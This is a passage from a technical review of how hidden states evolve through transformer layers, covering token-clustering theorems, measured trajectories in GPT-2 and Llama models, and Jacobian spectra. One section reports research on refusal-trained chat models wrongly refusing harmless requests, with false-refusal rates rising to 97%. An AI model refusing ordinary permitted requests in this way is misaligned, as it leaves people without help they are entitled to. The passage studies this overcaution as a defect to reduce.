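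When β is large, the closest pair of clusters merges first while the others barely move, and then the next pair merges. The energy rises in steps, with long flat stretches between mergers. Rigollet cites calculations in which the number of long-lived clusters grows roughly as √β. When Geshkovski and colleagues simulated tokens on the circle, the tokens settled into two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9.

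The long-lived clusters are more relevant to real networks than the final point is. If one layer counts as one unit of time, t = 356 corresponds to a network several times deeper than typical models. The final point seems even less useful with a causal mask, which GPT-2 and Llama both have. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* proves that the tokens still collapse to one cluster eventually. In a simulation, intermediate clusters last until at least t = 500. When the value matrix is the identity, the first token attends only to itself and never moves, so the others must converge to it. A model that reached this state would base every prediction on the first token alone.

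### Normalisation and long contexts

The flow puts tokens back on the sphere after each update, whereas the residual stream in GPT-2 and Llama can grow. Rigollet shows that this growth slows clustering, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

The effect is easiest to see with tokens that all start perpendicular to one another, as random tokens nearly do in high dimensions. By symmetry, all pairs then have the same cosine, ρ, at any given time. In the original flow, the gap 1 − ρ eventually shrinks as e^(−2t). If the vectors can grow, each one lengthens by about 1 per unit of time once the tokens are nearly aligned. The rate of turning therefore falls as 1/t, and the gap shrinks only as 1/t². Between t = 10 and t = 20, the gap falls by a factor of about 500 million in the original flow, but only 4 if the vectors can grow. The tokens still end up pointing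 the same way, but a network of ordinary depth may end long before they do.

Long texts have the opposite effect. In a text of n tokens with common cosine ρ, each token gives itself a weight proportional to e^β and gives the others (n − 1)e^(βρ) in total. For a fixed β, the others' total weight dominates as n grows, and attention returns nearly the same average to every token. To prevent this, β has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. If β = γ ln n, then as n grows, the outputs of a single attention layer all align when γ is below 1/(1 − ρ) and keep their original cosine ρ when γ is above it. With ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 tokens, the threshold corresponds to a β of about 18. Qwen and some other long-context models scale attention with ln n. Attention adds its outputs to vectors in the residual stream that still differ, so one layer with γ below the threshold does not make the tokens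 themselves equal.

### MLPs, general weights and noise

Much of the work from 2026 restores parts of the transformer that the original flow leaves out. In *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, Mireles James (2026) points out that the energy argument requires V to be symmetric and equal to QᵀK, in coordinates where the tokens lie on a sphere. Training doesn't impose either condition. For three tokens on an ellipse, Mireles James proves that some value matrices make the tokens circle forever after they merge, and finds strong numerical evidence of chaos with other matrices. In a system of 60 tokens, small disturbances grew in at least 26 independent directions. So with some weights, tokens do not draw together at all.

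*The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus, 2026) shows that MLPs can determine where tokens cluster, even though they act on each token separately. The result depends on whether the MLP's steering force is stronger than the most that the value matrix can stretch a unit vector. Above that threshold, a suitable MLP can bring almost any arrangement of tokens as close as desired to any chosen point, whatever the attention weights. Below it, there are attention weights for which no MLP can do this. The proof uses an MLP with a single neuron and a specially designed activation function, but a similar construction can send tokens to several different points.

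Maranzatto and colleagues then searched for the strongest push that each MLP could give in nanoGPT (a 12-layer model with the design of GPT-2 small), Pythia-410M and TinyLlama-1.1B. They compared it with an upper bound on the push from attention in the same layer. The two were often similar in size. The MLP's push exceeded the bound in several early layers of nanoGPT, and in a few middle layers and some near the end of Pythia-410M. This shows that MLPs can dominate attention somewhere on the sphere, but not that they do so where real tokens lie. Their further experiments suggest that the regions where MLPs dominate are small.

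An MLP can also create clusters where attention alone would not. If V is minus the identity, attention pushes tokens apart, and the lowest-energy arrangement spreads them evenly over the sphere. In *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026) prove that adding an MLP whose weights have a special symmetry typically makes the tokens in resting arrangements sit at separate points. On the circle with large β, a tight group of these points can hold at most about 57% of the tokens in a stable arrangement, so the tokens cannot all collapse to a single point.

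Weights that vary from layer to layer change the outcome again. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, draw a new random value matrix at every layer, as in a network before training, and scale each update by 1/√L for a network of L layers. They prove that two tokens end up either at the same point or at exactly opposite points. Opposite points have positive probability if cosh(2β) > d − 2, which for d = 1,024 means β above about 3.8. In the original flow, almost no starting positions lead to opposite points. Simulations with more than two tokens also produced opposite pairs, but nobody has proved this yet. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) proves that any number of tokens synchronise in a different model, where the same randomness acts on all of them.

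Other models give each token its own independent noise. *Phase transitions for the noisy transformer model in arbitrary dimension* (2026) interprets this noise as variation between layers that the flow ignores, and studies when an even spread over the sphere stops being the best arrangement. According to *Metastability and Sharp Propagation-of-Chaos Thresholds for Mean-Field Interacting Diffusions on the Circle* (2026), tokens on the circle change from spread to clustered gradually when attention depends weakly on similarity and abruptly when it depends strongly. Independent noise is a rough substitute for layers with different weights, because a trained network applies the same weights to every token in a layer.

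### The ALBERT histograms

The usual evidence that real transformers behave like the flow comes from ALBERT XLarge v2, a text model that uses the same weights at all 24 of its layers. Geshkovski and colleagues took one paragraph from a random Wikipedia entry and computed the cosine between every pair of its tokens at successive layers. The histogram of cosines shifted towards 1 with depth, and shifted further when they applied the same layer up to 48 times. Rigollet reproduces the histograms for layers 0, 5, 30 and 48, the last two of which are deeper than the trained model.

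ALBERT is also close to the most favourable case, because it applies one rule repeatedly, as the flow does, and has no causal mask. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama differ from it in both respects, so one paragraph of text run through ALBERT is weak evidence about them. ALBERT also has MLPs and several attention heads, so the histograms cannot show that the flow's mechanism caused its tokens to cluster.

A high cosine may not mean that tokens have lost their differences. Suppose several mutually perpendicular tokens of length 1 all have the same vector added to them, and that vector has length 5 and is perpendicular to them all. The cosine between any two tokens rises from 0 to 0.96, but the differences between them don't change, and a later layer could recover the original tokens by subtracting the common vector.

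Training can also make tokens leave a cluster. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) compares simulated tokens on a circle before and after training. Without training, the tokens quickly gathered at one point and stayed there. After training on one task, they gathered in the same way but moved away together near the last layer, and after training on another, they spread out again. In *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon*, Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026) say that models of this type have been remarkably predictive of trained transformers, but that their own version, a causal flow on the circle, is not meant to represent full transformers. The late escape suggests that such predictions may fail near the last layer, where the network produces its output.

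### One text and many texts

All these theorems are about clustering among the tokens of a single text. Studies of hidden-state dimension usually compare last-token states from many texts, so even complete clustering within every text would not limit the dimension of the set of states they compare.

In the self-attention flow, the tokens of each text can gather at a single point while the last-token states of different texts still cover the whole sphere. This follows from symmetry. The flow treats all directions alike, so applying the same rotation to every token of a text rotates the whole solution. If the tokens of one text gather at a point p, those of the rotated text gather at the rotated p, which can be anywhere on the sphere. For texts made of uniformly random tokens, the final last-token states are therefore spread evenly over the sphere and have dimension d − 1, just as they did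 at the start.

With a causal mask and the identity as value matrix, the last token converges to the position of the first. The last-token states of all texts therefore approach a single point if every text begins with the same start marker, but fill the same set as the first tokens if those vary. So the dimension of the last-token states across texts depends on how the texts begin, even though the clustering within each text is equally complete in both cases.

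Clustering doesn't necessarily reduce the number of dimensions that the tokens of a single text span, either. If n tokens start perpendicular to one another, the angles between them shrink as they converge but stay equal to one another. Subtracting the tokens' mean and rescaling therefore gives the same arrangement however close together they get, and its effective rank stays at n − 1.

The theorems support a version of claim 3, that the layers carry states towards a smaller set and keep them there, for the whole-sequence state. Fifty tokens on the unit sphere in 1,024 dimensions need 50 × 1,023 = 51,150 coordinates. Once they have formed three tight clusters, the whole-sequence state lies close to a set of dimension 3 × 1,023 = 3,069. For well-separated clusters and large β, the flow draws nearby states towards this set and holds them there for a long time. But the centre of each cluster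 can be anywhere on the sphere, so the last-token state, which is in one of the clusters, can still vary in all 1,023 dimensions.

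## Measured paths of hidden states through trained models

The clustering theorems do not establish how widely the last-token states of different texts spread in trained models, so this has to be measured. The usual method is to run many texts through a model, record the last-token state after every layer, and study the resulting trajectories. Sarfati and colleagues did this with GPT-2 medium, and the claim that trajectories follow a low-dimensional manifold comes largely from their work on "lines of thought".

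### 256 directions in GPT-2

Each experiment used between 3,000 and 14,000 passages from *Walden*. Each passage gave 24 vectors, one per layer, with 1,024 coordinates each. For each layer, Sarfati and colleagues put the vectors of all passages into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, which are directions ordered much as in principal component analysis. The singular values fell quickly, over several orders of magnitude. The researchers chose how many directions to keep based on the effect on the model's predictions, not on a variance cut-off.

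After every layer, they replaced the state with its projection onto that layer's first K singular vectors and passed the result on. They then compared the final next-token probabilities with the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. As K fell from 1,024 to about 256, the divergence rose only slowly, and at 256 it was about a tenth of the average divergence between predictions for unrelated passages.

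The figure of 256 is therefore a linear dimension for each layer, and the directions rotate substantially across the 24 layers. The count may be too low. Sarfati and colleagues define the truncation for the last-token state, and if the other 49 positions kept all their coordinates, attention could have restored at one layer some of what the truncation had removed at the previous one.

### A linear map plus noise

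Sarfati and colleagues also looked for a simple rule that predicts the state at a later layer from the state at an earlier one. They proposed

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w,

where x(t) is the last-token state after layer t and the columns of R(t) are that layer's singular vectors. The rule first finds the state's coordinates along the singular vectors of layer t. It then stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the two layers' singular values, which is what the diagonal matrix Λ does, and lays the results out along the singular vectors of layer t + τ. The random term w stands for everything the linear map misses.

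The predicted and true states looked alike as clouds of points. A linear classifier trained to tell them apart was right between 46% and 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because the rule copies the later cloud's singular vectors and singular values, so the two clouds have matching shapes by construction. If a layer kept the cloud's overall shape but randomly swapped the passages around inside it, the predicted cloud would still match the true one, even though the rule would be useless for predicting any individual passage's state.

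Sarfati and colleagues found that the linear map's errors on individual passages were close to Gaussian, with mean zero and the same spread in every direction. The variance per coordinate was about 0.64e^(0.18s), where s is the layer being predicted, so it grew by about 20% per layer and did not depend on the starting layer. Predicting layer 20 from layer 19 was therefore about as inaccurate as predicting it from layer 5, whereas in an ordinary diffusion the error shrinks as the gap gets shorter. Randomly swapped passages would also give errors that depend only on the predicted layer, so the fit does not show how much the linear map captures of the differences between passages.

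Sarfati and colleagues interpolated the rotations and singular values between layers to get a continuous path, which they described with a stochastic differential equation. Simulations that started at layer 12 closely reproduced the clouds of hidden states at the next four layers, at least in the four leading directions plotted. But the noise in this equation builds up from zero and, leaving aside the stretching, adds only about 16% of the fitted error variance over one layer. The interpolation is a mathematical convenience, as they acknowledge, and does not show that GPT-2's layers approximate a smooth flow.

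The paper describes its model as having few parameters. This is true of the noise, which has two fitted constants, but a rotation in 1,024 dimensions takes 523,776 numbers to specify. Including the singular values, 24 layers need about 12.6 million numbers, compared with 355 million weights in GPT-2 medium.

Three controls show what depends on training and on language:

- Random sequences of tokens followed a path similar to that of real text. A linear classifier could still separate the two groups at every layer.
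- In a GPT-2 with freshly randomised weights, the trajectories ran straight and nearly parallel, and the errors were far from Gaussian.
- When only layers 13 to 24 had random weights, the trajectories stopped at layer 12 and spread out a little around that point.

Training shapes the paths, but much of the route they share does not require meaningful input. None of the controls repeats the truncation test, so they don't show whether the number 256 results from training.

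The linear-plus-noise pattern also appeared in Llama 2 7B, where the error variance grew by about 31% per layer. It held through most of Mistral 7B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, but in these three models the last layer produced much larger errors than the formula predicts. The first few layers deviated in every model. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be responsible, but this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the first and last layers also stand out in Pythia models, which had no fine-tuning.

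### Llama 3.1 8B studied like a brain recording

Neuroscientists often treat the joint activity of many neurons as a path through a space with one axis per neuron. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts applied this approach to Llama 3.1 8B. They treated each of the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream as a "unit" and recorded its activity at 64 points through the network. As input, they used 1,000 short passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

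Across passages, the correlation between a unit's value at one recording point and its value at the next began above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Attention blocks changed the units less than MLP blocks did. This continuity can be expected because each block adds to what is already there, which preserves every coordinate unless the update is large, though Fernando and Guitchounts find it surprising because the residual stream has no special axes. Even a random walk behaves this way. After k independent steps of equal size, the correlation between the positions before and after the next step is √(k/(k + 1)), which is 0.82 after two steps and 0.95 after ten.

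The distance the state moved at each step was roughly constant at first and increased most steeply in the last third of the network. Fernando and Guitchounts call this acceleration. The cosine between successive states also rose over the same layers, so the state turned through a smaller angle at each step and, by that measure, slowed down.

They then plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from one recording point to the next and counted how many full turns the path made. The average was 10.74, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They interpret the turns as unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that a system can follow but readily leaves.

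A simpler reason for the circling is that any fluctuating quantity tends to move clockwise when plotted against its rate of change. While the quantity rises, its rate of change is positive, so the point is in the upper half of the plot and moves right. While it falls, the point is in the lower half and moves left. With the formula Fernando and Guitchounts used, a random walk with independent Gaussian steps turns by about 64 degrees per step on average, or about 11 full turns over 64 recording points. Shuffling the layers destroys the order of the points, which removes the turns in either case, so this control cannot distinguish an orbit from a random walk.

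To view the whole state, Fernando and Guitchounts trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each 4,096-dimensional state to two numbers. In the plane of these two numbers, the average trajectory curved at first and then straightened, with growing gaps between layers. The reconstructions were poor in the early layers and better later on. Because the autoencoder received states from all layers mixed together, it could do fairly well by encoding little more than which layer a state came from. Two numbers are enough to encode the layer, even if the states at each layer differ in hundreds of directions.

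The evidence for attractors comes from experiments in which Fernando and Guitchounts changed the model's hidden state and tracked where it went. They laid a grid, usually ten points by ten, over the plane of the first two principal components of all states pooled across layers. They replaced the state with each grid point in turn and followed it for 12 recording points. The state tended to return towards its normal path after a replacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended up far away after one at layer 0 or 31. Recovery was therefore best in the middle of the network, although in the abstract they describe attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers.

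A random walk would not come back, so the recovery supports the term "attractor-like". But the test used one prompt and measured the return in only two of 4,096 coordinates. It can't distinguish a return to a manifold that all prompts share from a return to this prompt's own trajectory. The correction might also come from earlier positions rather than the moved state itself. If those positions kept their normal states, attention would keep copying their usual information into the last position.

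### The manifold evolution framework

Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, turn these pictures into a general theory. They describe the hidden state as moving over a "semantic manifold" according to

dh/dt = −∇V(h) + g(h, u).

V is a landscape whose valleys correspond to stable meanings, and g is a push from the context u. Zhang and colleagues liken the MLP blocks to the first term and attention to the second, and describe this as an analogy, not a mathematical equivalence. The equation alone can describe any velocity field F, because one can choose any landscape V and define g as F + ∇V. The theory's content is therefore in three assumptions.

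| Assumption | Proposed test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| States concentrate near a smooth manifold of low dimension | Leading principal components hold over 85% of the variance | Three components hold 81.3% across all sequences; every single sequence passes |
| The state moves continuously | Distances between successive states are shorter than in shuffled or random data | Shorter distances go with more predictable text |
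| The manifold has several basins of attraction | States form well-separated clusters | Mean separation score of 0.517, where 1 is the maximum |

Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions on 1,080 runs. They gave four kinds of prompt to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and one prompt, "The future of AI is", to six models. They also varied how randomly the models chose tokens, and measured final-layer states over about 100 generated tokens. The distance between the final-layer states of successive tokens does not test the second assumption, that each layer changes the state only slightly, because it does not compare states across layers.

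For each sequence, the test of the first assumption keeps as many components as are needed to reach 85% of the variance, so every sequence passes. The pooled result is informative, but three components explain 81.3% of the variance, which is below the threshold.

The separation score does not establish basins either, because even genuine clusters would not show that nearby states move towards them. This score, known as the silhouette, compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Points spread evenly along a straight line, with no clusters, score about 0.63 when an algorithm cuts the line in half. Zhang and colleagues also report that the real sequences score significantly higher than the same states in shuffled order, but clustering ignores order, so shuffling should make no difference beyond random variation in the algorithm.

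Zhang and colleagues also show that their measures predict text quality after accounting for the model and the sampling settings. Leaving out the distance between successive states lowered the explained share of the variation in log-perplexity from 54.8% to 51.0%, while leaving out either of the other measures made almost no difference. The direction of the effect differs between their tables. In the main regression, longer distances go with less predictable text, with a coefficient of 0.015. In the table for the shuffling control, the coefficient is negative. Zhang and colleagues write that shuffling removes the effect, but the coefficient is −0.96 in the original order and still −0.55 after shuffling, and both are highly significant.

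Zhang and colleagues also built a controller that makes word choice less random whenever successive states are too far apart. In one comparison, it cut perplexity from 48.5 to 14.6 and reduced vocabulary variety. Less random sampling would have both effects even if the theory were wrong.

Two more studies follow hidden states across generated tokens instead of across layers. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings and let a small DeepSeek model generate its most likely answer. In about 90% of cases, the original and altered paths stayed close until the model chose a different token, and then separated abruptly. First-layer states over the generated tokens resembled random vectors, while last-layer states had a much lower dimension. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language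 models*, similarly report intrinsic dimensions that fall with depth in four model families, often to below ten. One of their controls shuffles the tokens, but their measures ignore order, so shuffling cannot change them. Each of these estimates describes the states from a single answer. Because successive tokens share most of their context, these states can have a low dimension even if the last-token states of different prompts fill the space.

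### FlowLens and curves ordered by layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied why models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse harmless ones, such as a request for help to "smash" an exam. Their tool, FlowLens, pools the last-token states of many prompts from all layers, treats each state as a separate point, and finds the principal components. In three Llama chat models, with questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the points formed a smooth curve ordered by layer. Each layer's states occupied their own region, and these regions grew larger in deeper layers.

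Liu, Zhou and colleagues kept three components because they estimated the collection's intrinsic dimension at 2.98 with a nearest-neighbour method. That estimate combines the differences between prompts at one layer with the movement from layer to layer, so even if it is accurate, it isn't the dimension of the states at any particular layer.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the curve is stable by removing the question mark from 450 prompts. This drastically changed the cosine similarities between states in the early layers. Positions along the first principal component hardly changed, with a correlation above 0.98 between the two versions at all layers. The researchers present this stability as an advantage of the method, but a component that mainly reflects depth would also be stable, because little in the prompt would affect it.

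Training changes the directions. As the share of refusal examples in the fine-tuning data rose from 0 to 100%, the cosine between the third principal direction and its original fell from 1 to 0.75, and the rate of false refusals rose from 63% to 97%. Liu, Zhou and colleagues then added a training term that rewards a model for concentrating the variance of its middle layers in a few directions. On one benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the score for answering properly rose from 0.51 to 0.86. This is better evidence than the curves that the shape of the states matters, but the term also changes the weights, and the improvement may have come from another effect of that change.

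### Growing vectors and a shared path

The smooth curves have at least three possible explanations that don't require a low-dimensional manifold at any layer. One is that hidden states get longer with depth. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that the average length in a Llama model is 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31. They attribute these figures to Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16 layers, so the figures probably come from a larger model. If the layer numbers are correct, the length grew by an average of about 16% per layer.

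This exponential growth is faster than updates of constant size could produce. If such updates were all perpendicular to the state, its length would grow as the square root of the number of layers, and if they all pointed along the state, it would grow linearly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to updates that line up with the state, but the updates must also get larger. The normalisation before each block prevents a longer state from automatically producing larger updates, so later blocks must have learned to write longer vectors.

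When the length of hidden states grows 16% per layer, the last five of 32 recorded states account for about 78% of the total squared length. Principal components of pooled layers therefore mostly describe the last layers. The same growth would make zones expand along a FlowLens curve even if every state kept its direction. It would also produce the acceleration in Llama 3.1 8B if each update were a constant fraction of the state's length. It may also explain the growing errors in the linear-plus-noise model. In Llama 2, the standard deviation of these errors rose by about 14% per layer, close to the growth in length that Liu, Zhou and colleagues measured.

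Fernando and Guitchounts found that the mutual information between a unit's values at successive recording points fell sharply in the early layers, while the correlation rose. The growth of the vectors may also explain this puzzling result. Mutual information measures any kind of statistical dependence, and rescaling the values does not change it. But their published formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the size of the grid cells. If their code followed that formula, the computed mutual information would fall as the values spread out, even if no information was lost.

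A second explanation is a path that all inputs share. Suppose that every state at some layer is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and an individual part with variance 1 in each of 25 perpendicular directions. Before the mean is subtracted, the common direction accounts for 80% of the total squared length, and the states seem almost one-dimensional. Afterward, each of the 25 directions accounts for 4% of the variance, and the effective rank is 25.

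Sarfati and colleagues did not subtract the mean before computing their singular vectors. In their plots, the trajectories of all passages form a tight bundle around a common route, and they suggest that the meaning of a text lies in its small departures from that route. Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted a single mean computed over all layers, as did Liu, Zhou and colleagues. The average state's movement from layer to layer therefore remains in the data and can dominate the leading components. Studying the differences between prompts requires subtracting each layer's mean separately.

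### A random walk in two components

A third explanation comes from principal component analysis itself. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes paths in which every step is random and independent of the others. The paper is about plots of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any such path. When there are many more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the path uses a new direction at every step and has no preferred plane.

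Its principal components nevertheless look highly structured. For a long walk, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that component k holds a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²).

The first component therefore accounts for 61% of the variance, the first two for 76%, and the first three for 83%. The exact shares are almost the same for a walk with 33 points, the number of hidden states in a 32-layer model. For long walks, the effective rank is about 5.1 regardless of the number of steps.

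Positions far apart on the walk differ by the sum of many steps, while neighbouring positions differ by only one, so most of the variance comes from the slow drift from one end to the other. Along principal component k, the position after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first component moves in one direction throughout, and the second goes out and back once. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A path that turns by 90 degrees at every step therefore appears as a smooth arc, with its points in order.

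If every step also includes the same vector, the first principal component captures this drift and the others behave as before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the training paths of two image classifiers, including the 25-million-parameter ResNet-50, resembled a random walk with drift.

They also considered a random walk that a spring-like force pulls back towards a centre. It starts out like a free walk, then stays at a roughly constant distance from the centre. With a strong pull, successive positions become nearly independent and the variance spreads evenly over many components. In this model, attraction makes the path look higher-dimensional, so a large share of variance in the first two components is not evidence of an attractor.

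These results describe a single path. If every prompt followed its own independent random walk, pooling thousands of walks would fill many directions and produce no common curve. The pooled curves in Fernando and Guitchounts and in FlowLens therefore show that different prompts move together. But a single random-looking route, shared by all prompts because they pass through the same weights, would be enough to explain why the curves are smooth and ordered by layer. Neither study compares its curves with a random walk or an untrained model. Zhang and colleagues report 81.3% for three components, close to the 83% for a single random walk, but the comparison is rough because their figure pools many sequences.

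### Results that survive these explanations

The truncation test on GPT-2 avoids all three problems. It takes principal directions across passages at one layer, so the random-walk result doesn't apply. It uses the model's predictions to evaluate those directions, and the model makes its predictions after the final normalisation removes differences in length. A shared path cannot explain the result either, because keeping only what all passages have in common would give them all the same prediction. The 256 directions kept must therefore contain most of what separates one passage's prediction from another's.

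Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) ran the most thorough controls on the shape of depth trajectories in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*. They used 150 short prompts and measured paths in the full space, without projecting onto principal components, in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Most of their paths follow the average of a prompt's token states instead of the last-token state. As controls, they repeated measurements with untrained weights, shuffled layers and random category labels.

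One measure tests whether prompts about the same subject, such as animals or vehicles, move closer together. It scales all states to length 1, then takes the average distance from a category's members to other prompts and subtracts the average distance between the members. The difference was near zero in early layers and peaked between 0.41 and 0.58 in later ones, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for random labels. Growth in vector length can't explain this result because the scaled states all have the same length, and a shared path can't because it moves all categories alike. But the study did not displace any states, so the attractor that Pandey and colleagues suggest remains untested.

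In the same study, the angle between successive updates averaged 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for small variations in wording. In untrained models, the averages for the different kinds of prompt differed by less than 3 degrees. A high-dimensional random walk would turn by about 90 degrees at every step, so these angles would rule it out as a description of the paths. However, the angles may not reflect how difficult the task is. A variation in wording can be as short as "a cat", and reasoning prompts are presumably longer, so the number of tokens could account for part of the difference.

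The small angles are hard to reconcile with the large angles that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found for individual tokens. Averaging over a prompt cancels the parts of the updates that differ between tokens, so the averaged path may be straighter than any single token's path.

Pandey and colleagues report that the two meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bank" were 5.6 times as far apart in the last layer of GPT-2 as in the first. The caption of the corresponding figure, however, gives a ratio of 6.5 "in mock data", so there is also reason to doubt the data. Their code is public, but the angles and distances are provisional until someone has rerun it on the real models.

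## How small disturbances grow or shrink from layer to layer

Recorded paths show where undisturbed hidden states go. The layers pull nearby states together when small displacements between those states shrink from one layer to the next. Each layer's matrix of derivatives describes how the layer changes a displacement that is small enough for it to act on almost linearly.

### Jacobians, eigenvalues and singular values

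The Jacobian of layer l is the matrix J_l = ∂h_{l+1}/∂h_l. Adding a small vector δ to the layer's input h_l changes its output h_{l+1} by about J_l δ. Because the layer adds an update to its input, J_l = I + R_l, where I is the identity matrix and R_l is the Jacobian of the update.

Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along those input directions. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector that it maps to a multiple of itself. A pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a plane in which the matrix turns vectors as well as scaling them.

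A matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors is called normal, and its singular values are the sizes of its eigenvalues. A non-normal matrix can stretch a vector by much more than the size of any of its eigenvalues. Take the matrix A with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so applying A repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector. But the first application sends (0, 1) to (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long, and the length falls below 1 only at the sixth application. The singular values of A are 4.06 and 0.06.

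Eigenvalues are even less informative in a transformer because each layer applies a different matrix. For example, if the next layer's Jacobian is the transpose of A, which has the same eigenvalues as A, the two layers together stretch some disturbances by a factor of 16.5.

By the chain rule, the product P_l = J_31 ⋯ J_l describes how a small disturbance changes between layer l and the end of a 32-layer network. Modest differences in stretching compound across layers. If every layer multiplies one direction by 1.1 and another by 0.9, the first ends up stretched about 615 times as much as the second after 32 layers, and the effective rank falls from 1.96 for one layer to almost exactly 1 for all 32.

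Random networks can also produce low-rank products. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* that the leading singular values of a product of random layers move apart exponentially with depth. Their layers have no residual connections, so the result doesn't carry over directly to transformers. Still, a low-rank product is evidence of learning only if an untrained network of the same design doesn't have one.

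### Spectra of three trained models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last-token states of 1,000 passages from WikiText-2. For OLMo, they also had a checkpoint from partway through training and one from before training, which shows what the architecture produces on its own.

In Llama's first five layers, the largest singular value is about a million times the smallest. This ratio drops to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, then climbs back to at least 100,000 in the last twelve. One measure of non-normality compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it sends them to. Their overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29 because the layers'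 updates become smaller relative to the identity, which is symmetric. The updates themselves do not become symmetric, since the overlap without the identity stays below about 0.20 at every layer.

Untrained OLMo was already close to symmetric, with overlaps of 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones. Training made the layers less symmetric, especially before the final third, lowering these overlaps to 0.65 and 0.86.

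Fernando and Guitchounts describe this pattern as a passage from rotation to symmetry, and note that about 98% of the eigenvalues, in every model and at every layer, come in complex pairs. That share is what one would expect without any learned rotation, because nearly all the eigenvalues of a large random matrix also come in complex pairs. *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?* (Edelman, Kostlan and Shub, 1994) proves that an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096 that is 51, which leaves 98.8% in complex pairs. Adding the identity shifts every eigenvalue by 1, so complex eigenvalues stay complex. The Gaussian assumption matters little, since *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same count for entries of ±1.

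The low overlap between input and output directions shows that Llama's early layers take in disturbances along some directions and put them out along others, as A does when it turns (0, 1) into roughly (4, 0). This isn't a sign of rotation, because a pure rotation is a normal matrix that stretches all directions equally, and these layers stretch some directions a million times more than others. Training did change the eigenvalues. In untrained OLMo they cluster tightly around 1 at every layer after the first, and in the trained model they spread into wide clouds.

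The researchers also grouped the coordinates of the residual stream into communities whose values rise and fall together. After training, 24 of OLMo's 32 layers amplified coordinates that bridge several communities significantly more than other coordinates, whereas no layer did before training. In Gemma, 13 of 42 layers amplified them significantly less. These results depend on the coordinate axes, which have little inherent meaning in a residual stream, so they are less informative about the geometry of the states than the singular values are.

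### From 436 directions to seven

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians together and computed the effective rank of the product. In Llama, it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive through the whole network. The effective rank for the whole stack was 5.9 in Gemma, which has 42 layers. In OLMo, it was about 326 before training and 42 after.

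The comparison with untrained OLMo is good evidence that training concentrates sensitivity, but the size of the effect is uncertain. To save computation, the researchers kept only the 512 largest singular values in these products, so the effective rank could not exceed 512. The results of 436 for Llama's last layer and 326 for the whole untrained OLMo stack are close enough to that limit that the true values may be much higher. When the researchers kept every singular value for the last layer of untrained OLMo, the effective rank was about 4,006. They say training lowers OLMo's rank by two orders of magnitude, which fits a comparison of 42 for the whole trained stack with 4,006 for one untrained layer. Comparing whole stacks gives a factor of about eight, or more if the limit lowered the untrained figure.

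Disturbances can survive in every direction even when the effective rank is seven. Suppose a network stretched one direction 140-fold and left the other 4,095 unchanged. Its effective rank would be 6.7, yet no disturbance would have shrunk. The singular values of Llama's product span several orders of magnitude, so many directions are weak compared with the leading few. But the effective rank alone cannot show whether the network shrinks these weak directions or only stretches the others more.

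### Removing the non-normal part

To find out whether the concentration comes from the eigenvalues or from non-normality, Fernando and Guitchounts altered the Jacobians directly:

1. They averaged the 1,000 Jacobians of each layer.
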